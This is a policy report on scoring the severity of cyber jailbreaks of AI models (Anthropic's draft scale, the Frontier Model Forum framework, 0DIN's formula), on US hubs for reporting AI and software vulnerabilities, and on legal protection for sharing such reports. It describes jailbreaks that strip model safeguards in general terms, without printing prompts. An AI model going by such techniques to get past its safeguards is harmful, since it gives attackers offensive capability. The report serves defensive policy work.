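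Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, got a 10. It was a flaw in Log4j, a component of many Java programs, and it let attackers run almost any code on an affected machine. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that about 10% of digital assets were vulnerable. An official who had never heard of Log4j could tell from the score that the flaw was urgent.

CVSS is much less useful for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber points out that the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the machine that has it, and cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the main US civilian cyber agency, has stopped basing federal agencies' patching deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure called SSVC. So the AI companies are borrowing an idea that CISA has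 partly moved away from, though CVSS still works as a common language.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June 2026 and published a fuller draft in early July. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and cited CVSS as a precedent. The person scoring a jailbreak rates it on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell good answers from bad.
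- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A single prompt that works first time scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

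The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational", even if it is public and very easy to use. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

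People usually think of risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. Adding the scores is consistent with this if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, because adding points on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Zero gain needs a separate rule because a harm of zero size poses no risk however likely it is, but a plain sum would still include points for likelihood.

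The resulting level is provisional, and the scorer may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include the lack of a near-term fix, greater severity when the jailbreak is combined with other unfixed flaws, and output dangerous enough on its own to require a response.

Anthropic also published example ratings, which Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a well-known way of slipping commands into a database, rates CJS-0 because it appears in common tutorials.

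The rules for how a company must respond at each level are less developed. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised on 30 June to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The same announcement gave no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

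In November 2026, the FMF released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only cyber jailbreaks. The FMF hopes all developers will use it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

| | Anthropic's draft | FMF framework 1.0 |
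|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope (together, "severity") |
| How soon it could cause harm | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery (together, "likelihood") |
| Top score for capability gain | 4 | 3, as for the other components |
| If capability gain is zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Capability gain limits the rest of the score |
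| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The biggest change is that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores in the FMF's framework, whereas in Anthropic's draft it has a special role only when it is zero. Suppose each component is scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gives attackers very little capability (1) but is broad, easy and public (3, 3 and 3) would total 10, while one that gives them the model's full hacking ability (3) but is narrow, difficult and obscure (0, 0 and 0) would total 3. A developer using a plain sum would therefore address the weaker jailbreak first. The ceiling limits the weaker jailbreak's score, and the floor keeps the more dangerous one's score from falling too low. Anthropic's draft leaves this second correction to the scorer's judgement.

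The FMF also defines the top score for capability gain differently. A 3 means that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards, whereas Anthropic's score depends on how much the output would help an expert. The FMF's definition is easier to test if the developer has an unprotected version of the model to compare. But a jailbreak that completely unlocks a model no better than a free hacking tool seems to fit the definitions of both 3 and 0. It would presumably score 0, since the framework gives no weight to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

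To score 3 for scope, a technique must work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A 0 for ease of discovery means that the attacker would need to spend heavily on running the model, or have privileged access or specialised infrastructure. Anthropic's draft also allowed a 0 for a technique that a trusted reporter was keeping confidential. If the FMF has dropped this rule, that is an improvement, because other people can still discover a technique that one researcher keeps confidential.

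According to the FMF, a score of 0 means that the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings. The FMF stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

### Log4Shell on both scales

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate its draft. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain, because the attacker would have gained a way into a large part of the world's computers. If someone did the same today, the model would be doing exactly the same thing, but the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

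The FMF's framework should give similar results. In 2021, the capability gain would be 3 if the model performed as well as it would have without safeguards. Today it would be 0, and the ceiling would keep the rating at the lowest level.

The two scales could differ over a hypothetical jailbreak that found Log4Shell in 2021 but worked for nothing else. Both would give it 0 for breadth or scope. Under the FMF's framework, the high capability gain would automatically keep the rating up. Under Anthropic's draft, the 0 would lower the total, and the scorer would have to raise the level by hand. The draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

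Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because the base score describes Log4j itself, and an unpatched copy is as vulnerable as it ever was. A jailbreak's score describes what an attacker gets from the model. An agency that handles both kinds of flaw therefore can't substitute one score for the other, since a jailbreak that gets a model to identify a flaw rated 10 may give the attacker nothing useful.

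### Amazon's jailbreak

In Anthropic's tests, other models matched what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Amazon's jailbreak therefore has a capability gain of zero, which is enough to score it CJS-0 and put it at the bottom of the FMF's scale too. These scores are unofficial and rely on Anthropic's tests.

The score depends heavily on what the scorer counts as the jailbreak's output. Amazon tested the technique on code with known or planted flaws, which was a fair way to find out whether it got past the safeguards but revealed little about what Fable 5 would have done with harder material. If the same rewording had led the model to a flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain might have been scored 3 or 4. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and only got through requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which its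 classifiers block as a precaution. To check that, someone, preferably from outside Anthropic, would have to try the technique on difficult code with undiscovered flaws.

In the June dispute, a scale would have turned the argument about whether the jailbreak was "narrow" into an experiment that CAISI could have run. That would have been a large improvement, although the scale alone would not have settled the dispute.

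The episode also shows that a low score may do little to protect a company. Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor but still fixed it before the government lifted the restrictions.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, a baseline that changes as other models and tools improve. There is a strong case for a moving baseline. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help defenders find the vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and to refuse only where helping would give attackers something new. A fixed baseline would push developers to keep blocking things that have long been routine, which would hurt defenders most.

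But the method can go wrong when several models share a flaw. Suppose the same universal jailbreak works on five equally capable models. Each developer can truthfully say that its jailbroken model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other four, so all five score the capability gain as zero and nobody treats the jailbreak as urgent. A government would care about what attackers can do with the five models together, and by that measure the jailbreak is worse than one that affects a single model.

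How likely this is depends on whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include or exclude such a model. The FMF's framework seems to count models with weaker safeguards, at least in Tom's Hardware's example of someone who wants to knock a website offline. If such models count, one developer's poor safeguards could lower the scores of jailbreaks found in other developers' models.

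An older scoring system has the opposite tendency. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that works on AI security, sets out this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, BM the share of models it affects, RT the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and FD how fully the model produces the forbidden material. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, can be adapted to 2 of 3 subjects, and produces 80% of the material scores 6.95. If it affected all five vendors and nothing else changed, it would score 7.95. The system doesn't account for whether the attacker could have found the same material in a library, so it will overrate some jailbreaks. But it does account for the danger of one jailbreak affecting several vendors' models, which the newer scales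 can miss.

Developers could keep the moving baseline and avoid most of this problem by comparing a jailbroken model with the tools that would still be available once every affected developer had fixed the flaw. Someone would have to test the jailbreak on all of the developers' models, and CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do that testing.

A moving baseline also makes old scores hard to use. If the average score of jailbreaks reported to an agency fell from CJS-3 to CJS-1 over two years, the agency couldn't tell whether safeguards had improved or dangerous abilities had become easier to get elsewhere. Recording the date and the comparison tools beside each score would help. CVSS base scores don't have a moving baseline, which is one reason people still use them despite their faults.

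### Who does the scoring

Anthropic's rule that judgement may only raise a score is a weak safeguard against a company that wants to play down its own flaws, because most of the judgement comes earlier, in deciding what counts as an existing tool and whether the output would speed up an expert. A company that decides both questions in its own favour gets a zero without having to lower the score afterwards.

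Outside testers already complain that developers dispute the severity of what they report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A published scale at least makes such disputes more specific, because a tester who disagrees with a score of zero can name the capability that no other model has and compare the models to check.

It is reasonable for companies to score jailbreaks first. They have the unprotected model, the logs and usually the only working copy of the technique, and a serious jailbreak is too urgent to wait for a committee to score it. The developer could give a provisional score right away, as some software vendors do for flaws in their own products, and a government tester could then check it.

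Resilient Cyber is more concerned about who owns the scale, and would rather move the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets guidelines for software security. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's writer is one of its founding members and admits bias. The other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA, as well as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so government specialists would have a place there that they lack in the FMF.

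Anthropic's part in this deserves some suspicion. Within three weeks of losing its models over a jailbreak it considered trivial, it proposed a scale on which that jailbreak scores nothing. This is because the scale doesn't count a jailbreak if other models can do the same, which was also Anthropic's main argument against the government.

Still, the rule is probably right. Amazon, whose report started the dispute, was among the companies working on the draft, and the FMF, to which both companies belong, kept the rule. This support isn't decisive, because all of these companies would benefit from a rule that makes restrictions less likely. CNAS's proposal of 26 June, published before Anthropic's, is better evidence. It sets out its own four axes for the government to judge jailbreaks on. One, "unlocks", also puts already-available capabilities at the low end. The other three are how many requests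 the technique works for, how many people could obtain or reproduce it, and whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Neither company-led scale has a separate axis for that last distinction, which matters a good deal for cyberattacks.

### What the scales leave out

Neither scale covers biological or chemical weapons, so a jailbreak that yields instructions for spreading a disease gets no score. Such jailbreaks are among the flaws that governments most want to hear about, and the FMF's members exchange them with one another. The scales also omit plans for physical attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used known jailbreak techniques to get viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

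There are good reasons to start with a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A scorer can give another model the same code and see whether it finds the same flaw. Nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen that way, and attackers might learn from a detailed public scale for biological jailbreaks which missing steps matter most. These problems justify keeping parts of a biological scale secret and giving government laboratories a large role in applying it, but they don't justify having no biological scale. 0DIN's system already scores chemical and biological material (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*), though it measures how much forbidden content a model produces rather than how much that content would help an attacker.

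*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write these levels within six months. They would rate models and the safeguards they need, so officials would still need a separate way to rank jailbreaks.

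The score also doesn't account for how the model is used. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live computer systems than against one that answers customers' questions. According to Business Standard, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A developer can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

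### Whether governments use them

No US agency appears to have adopted either scale, although Anthropic says the government gave feedback on its draft. Adopting the FMF's version now would be premature for any government, because the FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. The White House's unpublished framework for testing models before release might contain a threshold for jailbreaks.

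Anthropic hopes that its scale, together with its work with the government, will become the basis for rules that apply to every frontier developer. For the scale to serve that purpose, officials would have to decide what each level requires, such as how quickly a developer must report a CJS-3 and whether a CJS-4 justifies taking a model offline. Until they do, a company can report a jailbreak to the government as "high" without either side knowing what response should follow.

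## Government-run hubs for AI and cyber vulnerabilities

Even if companies and officials agree on how serious a jailbreak is, the report still has to reach someone who can act on it. The US government has announced several hubs and procedures for this purpose since the start of 2025. Most of them deal with flaws in ordinary software, including the many that AI models now find, and it is often unclear what they would do with a jailbreak report.

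### CISA's AI playbook

In January 2025, CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the part of CISA that works with companies. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024 in which government and industry specialists rehearsed their response to AI security incidents. It explains how AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them, but it doesn't create a new organisation.

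A company reporting a vulnerability describes the flaw, the affected AI system, and how the flaw was discovered. If an attacker has already exploited the flaw, the company also provides technical evidence, such as logs and the attacker's IP addresses, and describes its response.

The company also marks how far the information may travel. The markings come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams around the world use:

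- **Red:** only the people who receive it directly.
- **Amber+strict:** only people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **Amber:** the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know.
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

A working jailbreak would probably need an amber+strict marking. A competitor's safety team could test the jailbreak on its own models but couldn't forward it to customers. For hospitals, CISA could write a separate warning that left out the prompt and mark it clear. Compliance with the markings depends on trust because the protocol has no legal force.

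CISA then checks the report and combines it with information from other sources. Depending on the result, it may bring the affected companies together to plan a defence, begin coordinated disclosure with the product's maker, or publish an advisory.

This procedure suits a prompt injection attack that steals a user's email, which is clearly a security breach. A jailbreak is harder to classify. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a "security control". A safety classifier is arguably a security control, but an official could reply that it limits what a user gets out of the model, and that someone who gets past it hasn't broken into anything. Still, CISA sponsored CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks, so it hasn't treated jailbreaks as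 out of scope.

It is also unclear how much companies have used the playbook. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who said that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to. This uncertainty would make the playbook less useful.

### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent hub, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center to serve a technology rather than a sector of the economy.

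An AI-ISAC could well cover flaws in models. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information through it and brief the government, so that agencies could warn businesses about new threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a formal channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI systems. Such a channel would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange than anything else the US government has proposed. But the plan itself refers to sharing "AI-security threat information" across critical infrastructure, which could mainly mean information about attacks that use AI.

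In February 2026, the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said officials had no timeline, were considering several options, and were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups, and to design the AI-ISAC well enough that companies wouldn't later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". The leading developers already had such a group under the FMF's agreement, which was almost a year old.

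The government's AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since. In July 2026, CyberScoop's index of stories on the subject had nothing newer than February, which is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that in November a White House task force was still working on national standards for AI developers to share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

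A private organisation has the same name as the body that the Action Plan called for, but the two are different. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced this private AI-ISAC, which is based at the International Association of Certified ISAOs in Florida and offers to exchange threat intelligence between companies and governments.

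Part of the difficulty may be that AI isn't one of the US government's 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to add an AI sector, which would include model weights and the systems that developers use to evaluate models. Designation gives companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response and real-time threat intelligence. That help would be more useful against someone trying to steal weights than against a jailbreak, which a developer's own staff usually understand better than CISA does.

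### Project Glasswing

While officials were still discussing the AI-ISAC, Anthropic launched its own programme for software flaws, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

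The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own systems and open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These figures count flaws found, and users are safer only once someone fixes them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding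 them.

Partners are supposed to share what they learn with the wider industry. They can't safely disclose a flaw until the maker of the affected product has had time to fix it, so early on they can probably share more about how to use the model than about the flaws it found.

None of the launch partners Nolan names is a government body. Anthropic had privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks more likely, and the White House later approved a list of organisations that would get access. According to Axios, the Office of the National Cyber Director led the early calls with technology companies about Mythos, and CISA had a secondary role. The government therefore influenced who got the model, but Anthropic ran the programme.

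Glasswing was set up for software vulnerabilities discovered by AI, but its partners have also dealt with jailbreaks. Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the June restrictions, and Anthropic worked on its severity scale with Amazon and other partners. This cooperation is useful, but it doesn't give outside researchers a place to report jailbreaks.

### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 called for. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced its launch on 14 July 2026, six weeks after President Trump signed the order. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of War, and participation is voluntary.

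The clearinghouse is meant to handle the large number of flaws that AI models find. Suppose a bank, a power company and three security firms use similar models to scan the same open-source library. The volunteers who maintain it could receive five reports of one flaw, mixed with reports of flaws that don't exist. The real flaw stays unfixed while the volunteers check the reports.

Gold Eagle is supposed to sort this out in several steps:

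1. **Scanning.** Participants coordinate who will search which code, so that they don't all search the same library.
2. **Intake.** The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws found with AI, including reports from third parties.
3. **Validation.** It checks that each flaw is real and merges duplicate reports.
4. **Ranking.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws matter most and work on fixes.
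5. **Disclosure.** A report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's platform.
6. **Distribution.** Agencies and infrastructure operators receive the fixes, along with advice on which to install first.

Officials have described VINCE's role inconsistently. At the launch, they called a platform built with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a separate reporting channel that first sorts reports and then opens VINCE cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA also told people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). CISA's account is probably the better guide because it is later and more specific.

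Once a case is open, it follows CISA's existing *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which covers industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household products as well as ordinary IT. The goal is for CISA, the vendor and the person who reported the flaw to disclose it at the same time.

When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still creating a way to send vulnerabilities to participants without leaks, according to a senior White House official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also said that models such as Mythos would help look for flaws. This connects Gold Eagle with the company-led programmes, because the government is relying on the developers' models for some of the searching.

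Gold Eagle's published remit doesn't include jailbreaks. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports produced with AI's help. An ordinary software flaw in an AI product could presumably qualify, such as the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which OpenAI could patch like any others. A prompt that gets Claude to write malware is a jailbreak, so it falls outside the published remit even if someone uses the malware to exploit a flaw that Gold Eagle is trying to fix.

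### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after Gold Eagle's launch were most sceptical about scanning and validation. Katie Moussouris said that duplicate scanning could be prevented only among participants, because researchers elsewhere will go on scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, said worries about validation were probably a bit outdated, since organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from false ones.

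Capacity is a more serious problem. According to Moussouris, CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. This should help with sorting, but somebody still has to work out which of hundreds of products contain the faulty code, or persuade a reluctant vendor to fix a flaw.

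Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* makes the related criticism that the government and most private organisations still lack the basic internal processes that vulnerability disclosure requires. If a company can't install the patches it already has, getting reports faster won't make it much safer.

Gold Eagle could also become a target, because a database of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris asked why they would attack more than a thousand software projects if they could find all the bugs in one place. The official's promise of secure distribution addresses leaks while the information is being shared, but not a break-in at the database itself.

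Some critics see no need for the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos said the private sector was already doing a great job, and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of creating something new under the Treasury. Private schemes include Lightwell, launched by IBM and Red Hat; Athena, launched by Chainguard with companies including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, Cybersecurity Dive reports. OpenAI has Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026. CISA responds that Gold Eagle supplements private work and doesn't replace it.

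The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that a government has information that these private schemes lack. Spy agencies may know which systems a foreign state is trying to enter, so they can help engineers choose which flaws to fix first. Lorenc said that telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". Speed matters too. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw.

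These hubs depend on companies contributing what they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that participation could be one of the biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). Officials are also concerned about participation because, they say, Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress has to keep renewing.

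Nobody can say how well Gold Eagle is working. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the programme had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers, and no agency appears to have published any since. The government hasn't named the participating companies either, though Anthropic has said it will take part. Moussouris urged officials to set a baseline at the start, because without one there would be no way to know whether the programme had helped. Publishing the number of valid reports and the typical time to a patch would not help attackers.

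### A flaw in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government before the public. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

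The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to complete their switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

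The US government told Britain about the discovery and briefed its cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed that the weaknesses were new and real and affected algorithms now in use. It is unclear which other governments received a briefing. Those that didn't would have learned from the public statement that something was wrong, but not which of their systems to replace first. They can still move everything to the post-quantum standards, but that takes longer than starting with the weakest systems.

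Telling a government first made sense in this case because thousands of products usually contain the same encryption algorithm, so no single maker can issue a patch. Governments set many of the standards and can push banks, hospitals and their own agencies to change together. It is unclear whether the companies used Gold Eagle. They may have had good reason to contact officials directly, since a clearinghouse that shares information with many participants would have been a risky place for such a sensitive secret.

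The case shows that rival developers can coordinate with each other and with a government on a very sensitive flaw, but it is weaker evidence that they would do the same for a jailbreak. The flaw was in other people's cryptography, so reporting it made the companies look capable and responsible. A developer that reports a jailbreak in its own model admits that its safeguards failed, and Anthropic had already seen the consequences that such an admission could have.

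### Where a jailbreak can go

The existing and proposed hubs accept quite different things:

| Hub | Who runs it | Flaws in models | Flaws that models find in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | CISA | Yes, though jailbreaks are a doubtful case | Only in AI systems |
| AI-ISAC | DHS was to set it up | Probably, if it opens | Unclear |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Not in its published remit | Yes |
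| VINCE | CERT/CC | Yes, including jailbreaks | Yes |

VINCE is the closest to a working channel for sharing AI vulnerabilities. CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks that affected several companies, but the same analysts may now also have to handle a large number of software flaws from Gold Eagle. Jailbreak reports could easily have to wait behind them.

If Gold Eagle were expanded to cover jailbreaks, its staff would need access to the models, ideally including versions without safeguards, to check how much a jailbreak unlocks. CAISI has had such access, but the executive order doesn't give it a role in the clearinghouse. Removing duplicates would also be harder, because an attacker can reword one technique in thousands of ways, and staff would have to recognise the prompts as variations of it.

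To rank jailbreaks, a hub would need a severity scale designed for them. It would also have to share them more narrowly than software patches, which should reach as many users as possible. A working jailbreak should go only to the few developers whose models it affects. Operators of hospitals and power grids have no patch to install, so they need at most a warning that attackers may be using the technique.

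Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*) that officials could probably copy some existing channels to handle AI threats, but still had much to learn about what makes those threats different. Copying the channels seems reasonable for prompt injection and stolen weights. For jailbreaks, the government would probably do better to combine CERT/CC's experience of dealing with many vendors and CAISI's access to their models.

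No government hub yet has a reliable procedure for getting a reported jailbreak fixed by every affected developer. Anthropic takes part in Gold Eagle, but nothing published explains how that clearinghouse would handle a jailbreak. If Anthropic found one that also worked on Gemini and Grok, it could tell Google through the FMF and report the flaw to CAISI, but it would still have to contact SpaceXAI separately or ask CERT/CC to do so.

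## Legal protection for companies that share with government

If Anthropic wanted to tell CAISI about a jailbreak that also worked on competitors' models, its lawyers would probably first ask whether anyone could sue the company for sharing the information, whether a regulator could use it against the company, whether a journalist could obtain it, and whether discussing it with competitors could count as collusion.

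In the United States, legal protection for these companies depends mostly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to warn one another and the government about cyberattacks. Sharing under the act is voluntary. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share information "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a privacy statute, for example, can't forbid it.

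The act protects only cyber threat indicators, which describe an attack or a weakness that an attacker could use, and defensive measures, which are tools or techniques that detect or block an attack. The company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove any personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a cyber threat indicator, so a company that reports one can't be sure of any of the act's protections.

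### Can anyone sue over the report?

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator if the company followed the act's rules. Those rules let a company share with a competitor through any channel, but sharing with the federal government usually has to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), by filling in CISA's web form, emailing CISA or connecting to its automated system.

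The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains two exceptions. A company that has properly shared an indicator may then discuss it with another federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defence. A regulated company may also talk to its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

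CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a company that sends a jailbreak directly to CAISI normally doesn't get this immunity. The same is true of the Treasury, which the guidance names among the agencies outside the DHS channel. The company isn't protected even if the agency immediately forwards the report to DHS.

A careful company could email CISA first, then discuss the jailbreak with CAISI under the first exception. This is easy, but it spreads the information to other agencies. The U.S. Code requires procedures that pass indicators from the DHS channel automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Even an indicator that a company sends directly to CAISI is supposed to reach all of them as quickly as practical. CISA's automated system would be a particularly bad place for a working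 jailbreak, because it also sends what it receives to every other participant.

It is less clear whether the law protects reports to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads and CISA helps to run. A report that a company submits through CISA's form is probably protected, but one that it emails to a Treasury official probably isn't. The president could remove the doubt by designating the Treasury to run a second official channel, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. It is unclear whether the president has done so. The president could also designate Commerce, but the law excludes the Department of Defense and the NSA.

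For information that qualifies as an indicator, the protections vary by recipient:

| Recipient | Immunity from suits over sharing | Exemption from US public-records laws | Limits on use by regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor, or the FMF | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| CISA, through the DHS channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI or the Treasury, directly | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI | No | No | No |

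UK AISI is in the last row because the act covers sharing with the US government and with "non-Federal" entities, a term it defines to exclude foreign powers, including foreign governments. A company may still send a jailbreak to UK AISI, but without the act's protection.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic has better protection from lawsuits when it tells Google about a jailbreak than when it tells CAISI, the US government's specialists in testing AI models. Congress wrote the act before CAISI existed, and presumably wanted reports about hacked networks to go to one place in government.

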